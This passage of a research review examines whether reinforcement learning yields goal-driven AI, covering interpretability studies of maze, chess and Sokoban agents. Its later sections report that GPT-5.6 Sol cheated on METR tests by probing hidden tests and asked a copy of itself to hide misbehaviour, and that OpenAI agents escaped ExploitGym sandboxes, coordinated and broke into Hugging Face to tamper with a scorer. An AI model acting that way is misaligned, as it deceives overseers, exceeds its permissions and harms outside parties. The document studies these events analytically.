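They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and predicted the rest. For agents trained without distracting objects, the scores correctly predicted which object was more popular in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Training had shown these agents only one object at a time, so they had never needed to rank objects. This is better evidence of coherent preferences than a single agent heading for a corner, though it covers only one kind of choice.

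The preferences didn't simply follow the latest reward. Agents kept valuing features from the first stage after a second stage that no longer rewarded them, and agents that had trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. Brown and Young explain much of this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, suppose training raises the score of the rewarded object to 2:

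1. The agent trains on a red cross. Red and cross each gain 1.
2. It then trains on a red diamond. Red already supplies 1, so the diamond is 1 short of the target. Red and diamond share the increase, which leaves red at 1.5 and diamond at 0.5.
3. Cross keeps its value of 1.

If the agent places no value on blue, it will choose a blue cross over a blue diamond 62% of the time, even though it trained on a diamond more recently. The first goal survives and slows the learning of the second. The full model also lets some features count for more than others. With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, it predicted their choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

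This somewhat supports the idea that human-like motives from pretraining could survive later RL. But Brown and Young's two stages were equally long, whereas Byrnes is concerned about RL that far outweighs the imitation before it.

The network and the images also affect which feature an agent learns to follow. Brown and Young's agents mostly generalized by shape, while Langosco and colleagues' mouse followed colour. Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent, with one type of network, so their results don't show how widely these patterns hold.

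### Small agents

All of these RL agents are small. Brown and Young's agents move through eight-by-eight mazes and have 4.8 million parameters, while the language model Gopher has nearly 60,000 times as many. Langosco and colleagues trained each of their agents in about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The newer studies added more agents and better methods, but none tested an agent close to the size of a large language model.

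Such agents don't know that they are in training, so they can't hide a goal or behave well to keep it. Their goals can only be things like corners and colours, because they have no concepts of people or of their own reward machinery. A larger agent might understand what its designers meant and generalize better, or it might have more candidate goals that fit its training. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as an open question. They add that many of their examples were built to fail, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

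Greater ability wouldn't necessarily correct a mistaken goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is systematically wrong, improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. LeCun's agent and Sutton's OaK would both plan this way, and their designers want to improve the world model as much as possible.

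## Planning and goals found inside trained networks

When a network steers a mouse to the corner of a maze, researchers can examine the network's activations to try to learn whether it represents the corner as a destination, which the mouse's path alone doesn't reveal. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network calculates between its input and its output.

### How to read and edit activations

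A probe is a small formula fitted to predict a fact from a network's activations. For the heating agent, researchers could record its activations g₁, g₂, … at many moments and note whether the boiler came on within the next two hours. They would then choose weights so that the sum w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … was high if the boiler came on in that time and low if it didn't. If the sum also predicts this on new days, the activations contain information about the agent's later actions. The probe itself might be computing the answer, so researchers also train one on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations and check that it does much worse.

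A successful probe, like the predictors in OpenAI Five's memory, can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. They can add the probe's weights to the activations, which raises the probe's weighted sum. They can also run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If the output changes a lot, those activations carried information the network used.

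### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right corner, in this case anywhere within a five-by-five region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances in each maze was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the agent would reach the cheese, so the agent's choice depended partly on the layout.

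The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would have no reason to use the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The cheese seems to attract the agent more strongly when the two are close together in the image.

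Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

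They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, in one of the cheese channels. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well at sending the agent to places far from the route to the top right corner, and editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Moving the actual cheese still redirected the agent better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

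In another experiment, they subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit for the corner made it more likely to go there, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. This fits the shard theory of Turner, who supervised the study. But Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edits may therefore change where the agent thinks the cheese is rather than how much it wants the cheese. An agent whose only goal was cheese would also go to the wrong place if an edit changed where it thought the cheese was. So the evidence for several goals comes mostly from the agent's choices, and the edits show that it represents at least one of its destinations.

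### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally searches through many possible moves before it plays. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its 109-million-parameter network with the search switched off. The network still plays very strong chess on its own, and the researchers wanted to know whether it looks ahead to future moves or just recognizes good-looking ones.

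In one puzzle used to test the chess network Leela, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a White rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved yet.

Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then replaced Leela's activations on the original board with those from the changed board, one square at a time. In the tenth of 15 layers, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding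 the changed square and the destination of the first move, the one with the largest effect would on average lower that 50% only to about 37%.

Leela also has a component that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million numbers of this kind to zero would lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the destination of the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

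These puzzles were unusually hard to solve without looking ahead, and the researchers followed only one line of play in each. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a network that plans may not act on its plan.

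Leela is imperfect evidence about learning from reward. This version learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so its look-ahead might come from copying a planner.

### Plans in a model-free agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied an agent called DRC that learned Sokoban by model-free RL, without a planner to use or imitate. Its network has a memory and runs its layers three times before each move.

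In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent seemed to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its planned routes became more accurate.

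To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They edited the activations of each square (x, y) with

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

where w holds the probe's weights for the answer they wanted the agent to represent. On the short route, this was "never". At the start of the long one, it was the direction that led along it. After edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of levels and, in a separate set, pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Edits with random weights succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

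In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the agent on harder levels and could read most of its box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Circling gave the network more time to compute, and when the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Training had taught the agent to accept a small loss for a better result later, but only within the same level.

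In 2024, the researchers found no sign that the agent compared the values of different plans, but they had low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified 59 channels that store the planned routes. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

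The 2025 paper concludes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, an AI that has learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. The activations work somewhat like estimates of value, but they don't match the reward. The reward function subtracts 0.1 points for each step, while the activations don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

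This supports Turner's view that training on reward needn't put the reward inside the agent, and extends it to an agent that plans. It also means that an agent built without a planner may still learn to plan. How widely this applies is unclear. DRC's grid-shaped memory matches the Sokoban board, which may make planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

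### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero has a planner by design, so researchers have studied what its model learns about the game. The original paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), describes a model that doesn't output the next screen and isn't trained to predict it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added that training and found that the model matched the game more closely, but MuZero's performance hardly changed.

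He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained dozens of MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

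MuZero's policy network normally steers its search towards familiar moves. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all moves alike, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, which made the test harsher than normal use. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout, but worked to some extent in the pole-balancing game. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network in two of the three games, but much less than planning with the true rules did. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) also found that the model loses accuracy over longer simulations, though they emphasize that planning can correct for its errors.

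The warehouse planner needed an accurate prediction about a switch it had never tried. MuZero's models are worst at this kind of prediction, so its search for the highest reward depends heavily on habits it has already learned. This makes MuZero less likely to discover a way to tamper with its reward, but also less likely to find the unfamiliar strategies that Silver and Sutton want. A better world model would make both more likely.

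### What would count as a unified goal

None of these networks has a goal that extends beyond its current game or level. The maze network doesn't seem to have a unified goal either, since its choices reflect several influences that depend on the situation. But a small network trained on one task may not need one, and the maze agent's training hardly ever made it choose between the corner and the cheese. An agent that ran a company for years would have to trade money against time and reputation every day, and training might favour consistent choices. The maze result is therefore weak evidence about large agents, but this argument isn't evidence that large agents do develop a unified goal.

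To find a unified goal, researchers would need an agent that does several unrelated jobs, such as writing software, managing a budget and planning experiments. They would look for a single set of activations that rates possible outcomes in all of these jobs and in new ones. Editing those activations to favour money, for example, should shift the agent's choices towards money in every job. The ratings should also depend on what happens after each job ends. If every edit affected only one job, the agent would probably have separate goals. Finding a representation of the current task wouldn't be enough, because an agent that follows instructions needs one and may replace it with each new request.

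Recent work has looked for narrower goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) locates a few components in language models that represent the next step of a coding task before the model starts to write it. Activations from these components can trigger the same step in a different programming language, so the components represent more than particular words. The paper also uses them to describe a misaligned model's intentions, but its main experiments concern steps within a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a language-model agent for its destination and plans in a grid world. It argues that identifying an agent's goal from behaviour alone requires strong assumptions, which probably don't hold for such agents.

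Researchers also disagree about what it means for a network to have a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes studying the form of a goal representation separately from its meaning. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because calling a system goal-directed only means that a certain formal model fits it well. This is a good reason for caution about calling the Sokoban agent an optimizer. The objection matters less for the test across several jobs, since researchers can measure whether one edit changes an agent's choices in every job without agreeing on what a goal is.

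None of these studies ran that test on a large agent trained mainly on reward. DeepMind's XLand agents might be a good place to start, though researchers would have to check whether anything inside them stays the same when the goal in their input changes.

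## What happens as language models receive more reinforcement learning

Today's language models offer a partial test of whether learning from reward produces unified goal maximizers, partial because they keep much of what they learned from human text. They start as text predictors, and developers then train them with RL on tasks such as mathematics and programming. If RL pushes a system towards the optimizer picture, models that have had more of it should show more of its three properties: unity, a long horizon and persistence. A model that shows none of them may just have had too little RL, so the test also depends on how much RL contributes to these models.

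### How much RL adds

Developers use RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, and the model makes several attempts. The program gives a point to each attempt with the right answer, and the algorithm makes the tokens in those attempts more likely. The same update trained the heating agent, which chose boiler settings instead of tokens. Nobody shows the model how to reason, so in principle it could find methods that no person has written down.

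Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, doubted that RL teaches models new ways of reasoning. They compared RL-trained models with their base models, the same networks before RL, and found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the RL-trained models used. As RL went on, the range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank. Six popular algorithms for RL with verifiable rewards gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

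RL can greatly raise a model's success rate without giving it a new ability. Suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and the base model gives each correct token a 93% chance. It writes the whole solution with probability 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about once in 1,400 attempts. If RL raises the 93% to 99%, the model succeeds more than one time in three. But someone could have got the same solution from the base model by sampling it a few thousand times and checking the answers.

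The same reasoning fails for long tasks. If the solution is 1,000 tokens long, the base model's chance of producing it is about 3 in 10³², and no practical amount of sampling would find it. Real text is less uniform than this calculation assumes, since most tokens are nearly certain and a few are hard. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it means very little that a base model could have produced work that takes hours.

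In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues' paper, among others, to support his claim that language models get their abilities "almost entirely" from imitation. Victor Levoso objected in the comments that RL makes up a growing share of training, so papers about earlier models may soon be out of date. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues, arguing that RL can take a model beyond its base if the order or difficulty of the training tasks is chosen according to a curriculum. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, which was only that current methods had not realized RL's potential.

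Even if every developer published RL's share of computing power, we could not infer from it how much RL had changed a model's behaviour. The reward for a piece of output carries much less information than human text of the same length, as in LeCun's comparison with a cake, so a developer could use as much computing power on RL as on pretraining and still change the network much less. But a small change can greatly affect behaviour, because RL can make a rare habit common without teaching the model a new ability. A base model can imitate both honest work and cheating, since human writing includes descriptions of people who cheat in exams and programmers who exploit bugs. If a checking program can't distinguish a proper repair from code written only to pass the test, RL rewards both equally, and it favours the trick if the trick succeeds more often.

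Yue and colleagues' result, if it holds for newer models, is only mildly reassuring about motives. It suggests that RL strengthens patterns the model learned from human text instead of creating nonhuman ones, but human text includes dishonest characters, and RL may make the model behave like one of them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

In June, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn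 about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

The model cheated so often that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
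| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers ignore those five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the five it could have solved honestly. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as a robust measurement.

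The cheating resembles the boat's endless circles in CoastRunners, but the boat was being trained on its score, so the score could have reinforced the circling. METR's tests don't train GPT-5.6 Sol. The model must either have already had a tendency to exploit tests, or have worked out during the task that its work would be scored and how to get a good score. METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment, so it was at least capable of working this out.

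METR also thinks the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may be partly due to the test setup. METR focused on what the model could do, not on its motives, so the report does not measure how much of the cheating came from RL.

OpenAI told METR about other incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI caught and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what its chain of thought should look like, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much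 less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

This is Bostrom's warning about the machine that calculates pi, applied to a real product. A patient agent with a far-reaching goal would not reveal itself by cheating on a programming test, so GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating is some evidence that this particular model has no such goal. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

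### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from outside systems. But the agents found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the tasks and about 700 of them joined the attack.

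Investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so as to trick it or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted access to shared computers or login details. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* gave the search for solutions as the explanation, reporting that the models had expected Hugging Face to host the answers to their tests.

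The agents had already found a general way to get answers without doing the tasks, which is why they were concerned about the scorer. They expected it to fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they looked for ways to make their answers appear legitimate. But Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* explains that no such check existed, and that the answers would have earned full marks.

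These agents spent days acting on a mistaken theory about how the test would judge them. An agent that merely repeated whatever had earned reward would have submitted its answer and moved on. In that respect, these agents were more like the warehouse planner than like the policy that found the switch by luck. Their theory came partly from reading the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, which an agent with no knowledge of human language could not have done.

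Other details fit badly with the idea that each agent was maximizing its own score. Some agents ended their runs early so that others could learn about the scorer, and some took actions that risked failing their own tasks. One passed its work to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have had no reason to do any of this. The agents may have wanted the group to succeed, or they may have been acting out the familiar human role of a loyal team member. Greenblatt's summary doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

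According to Social Europe, a minority of the agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical and outside the scope of their task. Most of the activity came from one unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt doesn't report which model refused. If the agents that refused were copies of the same model as the attackers, then that model's behaviour depended a good deal on circumstances or chance, which would make it less likely that every copy shared a fixed goal.

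The investigators found that the agents put much effort into disguising their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This counts against the idea that the agents were plotting against their owners. But the evidence was mainly the agents' written reasoning, which can omit factors that influenced a decision. The investigators also reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded other questions, such as how well the safeguards had worked.

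### A habit, reward seeking or a lasting goal

Newspapers and experts have described these events as cheating, as disobedience and as an AI with aims of its own. Each description implies a different cause. An agent may have a habit of taking shortcuts, it may be seeking reward, or it may have a lasting goal that a high score happens to serve. All three lead to reward hacking while a test is running. They come apart when circumstances change:

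| Cause | If the agent learns that nobody will score its work | When the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of taking shortcuts | It still takes them | It stops |
| Reward seeking | It loses its reason to cheat, and perhaps its reason to do the task | It stops, unless it can influence later scores |
| Lasting goal | It does whatever serves the goal | It continues, and tries to keep any access or resources it has gained |

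The METR and Redwood inquiry examined events that had already happened, so it couldn't run either test. The agents' interest in the scorer is the clearest sign so far of reward seeking in a large system, but when a task exists only as a test, it is hard to tell whether an agent wants to pass the test or complete the task. Scoring well on ExploitGym also isn't the same as receiving reward in training. An agent could treat the scorer as an obstacle to finishing its assignment, much as a student might cheat to pass a course without valuing marks for their own sake.

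The evidence for a lasting goal is weaker. Agents cooperated across runs by leaving messages and work for others, but their shared project was still to pass the tests. Greenblatt's summary does not describe agents saving up money or access for later use. The investigators did label the main model the "highly-persistent internal model". Developers have an obvious commercial reason to want a model that works on one assignment for days, but that is different from a model that keeps the same goal from one assignment to the next.

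LeCun thinks even this interpretation reads too much into the incident. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports an interview with Fortune in which LeCun blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said he had "zero concerns" about them.

LeCun is right that the attack needed a faulty sandbox and that the agents' efforts stayed close to the task OpenAI had given them. But nobody asked them to break into another company. They followed instructions only in the way Omohundro's chess robot does when it stops people from unplugging it, by pursuing the assigned result and ignoring limits that their designers took for granted. LeCun's reading is therefore a good argument that the agents had no secret aims, but it does little to answer the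 older worry, which never depended on such aims.

A Social Europe article reaches a similar conclusion in more detail, describing the incident as obedience instead of rebellion. It argues that the agents lacked agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate goals, because they kept pursuing tasks that people had set, including impossible ones. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. A system that pursues an assigned goal by any available means may be just as hard to control as one that chose the goal for itself. But an assigned goal normally ends or changes when the system's owners assign another.

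Researchers also disagree about whom to blame. The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* contrasts the views of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI. Bengio said that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended. Dignum replied that software has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose, so the breach is evidence about the developer's precautions. She wants stricter testing before release and liability for foreseeable harm, whereas talk of what a model "wants" tends to lead to technical research on alignment.

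People who think RL produces dangerous goals agree that those goals come from the developer's incentives. The disagreement is over whether a trained system can keep such a goal in settings where those incentives no longer apply, as the mouse kept its preference for the corner in new mazes. Dignum's remedies would be useful whichever side is right.

The language people use can make this harder to judge. In a widely read post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the episode as the rise and fall of three secret AI civilizations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this wording dangerously misleading, but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing and sandboxes needed to improve. Marcus (2026) sided with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence,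 called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Readers can accept that warning without believing that the agents formed civilizations, because a group of agents that games its tests this persistently is hard to supervise whatever is going on inside it.

### Did RL cause it?

According to Social Europe, RL played a central role. Agents had learned to communicate and hack while solving RL training tasks earlier in the year. OpenAI then cleaned its systems and removed the communication channels, but the agents rebuilt them from scratch because training had reinforced the behaviour. If this account is right, the behaviour was stored in the network, since it persisted after the agents lost everything they had written down.

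A reinforced habit would be enough to explain this, without the agents having remembered a plan or kept a goal from May to July. But if they could rebuild an entire system of cooperation in new circumstances, the habit was very flexible, not a fixed sequence of moves.

The investigators have not confirmed this causal explanation. OpenAI said in a presentation that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and Greenblatt notes that those events fell outside the inquiry. After the incident, METR called for investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether developers can trace the misbehaviour to particular RL training runs that reinforced it, or whether it emerged suddenly. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

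### Systematic errors and random ones

Coordinated attacks make the news, but they say little about how a model usually fails. The optimizer picture predicts that a capable system's failures will tend in one direction, because they all serve one goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by separating systematic errors from random ones. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

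error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results vary between attempts. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose mistakes are entirely random.

For example, suppose a programming task has one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model that passes half the time averages 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the target of 1, so bias² is 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so incoherence is 50%. A model that always fails has a bias² of 1, no variance and an incoherence of 0%.

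Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on tasks including science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When a model reasoned more than usual for that question, its errors were more random, although it was about as accurate.

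Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time to a safety question about disconnecting the model. An agent with a far-reaching goal should have a steady reason to avoid being disconnected, and a model that answers at random doesn't seem to have one. But answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what a model would do.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more systematic errors on easy general-knowledge questions but more random errors on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

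The way incoherence is calculated complicates this conclusion, because on a single pass-or-fail test it equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence is 90%. It is more reliable than the model that passes half the time, but it scores as less coherent because its few failures are unpredictable. Incoherence therefore describes the failures that remain and doesn't measure how purposefully the model works.

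Variation in results can also hide a stable aim. If a thief tries a different window every night and only occasionally gets in, the results look random, but the thief's purpose is the same. Hägele and colleagues measured errors against the right answer because bias has to be relative to some target. To detect a hidden goal, they would have had to know the goal and measure errors against it instead. They say that finding hidden goals remains important.

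Their experiment with artificial optimizers is more direct. They trained networks of different sizes to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that larger networks learned the right destination sooner than they learned to get there without wandering. But these networks learned by imitation. In RL, a network trains on the results of its own steps, including its mistakes, so it gets practice in recovering from them. That practice might reduce variance, but the experiment didn't test this.

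Combining several attempts also reduces random errors. With o4-mini, averaging the answers from several attempts cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts and did not change bias. The researchers point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again. Many agents working together could still check one another's results before acting. The ExploitGym agents did something similar when they pooled what they had learned, so a group may behave more coherently than any of its members. Nobody has measured this difference in coherence in the Hugging Face transcripts.

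Hägele and colleagues' most important caveat concerns faulty rewards. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what people intended. Suppose the model's deviation is 0.1, the objective's is 0.2 and the variance is 0.27. Bias² is then (0.1 + 0.2)², or 0.09, and variance makes up 75% of the error. Now suppose a much better model matches its objective exactly and has a variance of 0.02. The objective is still off by 0.2, so bias² is 0.04 and variance makes up only a third of the error. As the model improves further, nearly all of its error comes from the faulty objective.

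Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, whereas METR's and OpenAI's tests could reward answers that the model had obtained by cheating. The studies don't contradict each other, because a model can fail at random on a well-specified task and reliably exploit a badly specified one. This is also why Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking more important.

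### Scale, tools and test design

None of this evidence isolates the effect of RL. GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the models in *The Hot Mess of AI* in more than the amount of RL it received, and any of those differences could explain why it cheats. For example, a more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, even if both are equally willing to use them. *The Hot Mess of AI* also didn't compare versions of one model with more and less RL, so the randomness it found may be due to how little RL the models had received, or may persist no matter how much they receive.

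Tools are another difference. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run code and send data over a network, while a chatbot that can only write replies can do neither. When developers give a model more RL and more tools, its misconduct may increase because the tools let it do more, even if its inclinations haven't changed.

The design of the tests probably mattered too. Social Europe reports that about 30% to 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. Given such a task, a model trained never to give up will tend to look for a way around the rules instead of reporting failure. The same model might have worked honestly on tasks it could solve. METR's remark about prompts also supports this. A clear instruction to stop and report an impossible task could reduce cheating without changing any lasting goal.

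An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would give copies of one base model different amounts of RL, then test them all with the same tools on the same mix of possible and impossible tasks. In some tests, they would truthfully tell the agents that the work would not be scored. They would also assign unrelated jobs, such as accounting and software repair, and let agents carry money or access from one job to the next. If RL alone makes models more like unified goal maximizers, the copies with more RL should more often give up present rewards for later ones, and should use what they save from every job for the same purpose. More cheating on impossible tasks would, by itself, show only that RL had made them better at passing tests or more determined to pass them.

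## How well experience-driven systems work so far

Language models keep too much from human text to settle what learning from experience would produce. Some existing systems come closer. They differ mainly in where they start:

- **From scratch.** The network starts with random settings and learns only from what happens when it acts.
- **From a world model trained on recordings.** The network first learns to predict recorded events, then plans or practises inside its own predictions.
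- **From a pretrained model.** The network first learns to predict human text or copy human actions, and RL then improves it.

Researchers have tried all three on the same problem, digging up a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The player has to gather wood, stone and iron and craft a series of tools. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### From scratch: DreamerV3 and DiscoRL

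*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learns a world model while it plays and also learns to predict reward as part of that model. Its policy and critic then train on 16-step sequences predicted by the model. In the real game, the policy acts without looking ahead.

With one set of settings, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized algorithms on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers trained a new agent for each task, so no agent had to weigh one task against another.

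In Minecraft, an agent trained without recordings of human play found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Its task was easier than a human player's, because it could craft a tool with a single command and break blocks faster.

DreamerV3 completed this long task even though it heavily discounts delayed rewards. Its discount factor is 0.997 per step and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so a reward loses half its value for roughly every 12 seconds of delay. At the start of the game, a diamond 24,000 steps away is worth practically nothing (0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ of its full value). The agent gets that far because the researchers reward it for each of 12 items along the way, ending with the diamond. An agent can therefore finish a long project without a long-term goal if someone rewards it for each stage.

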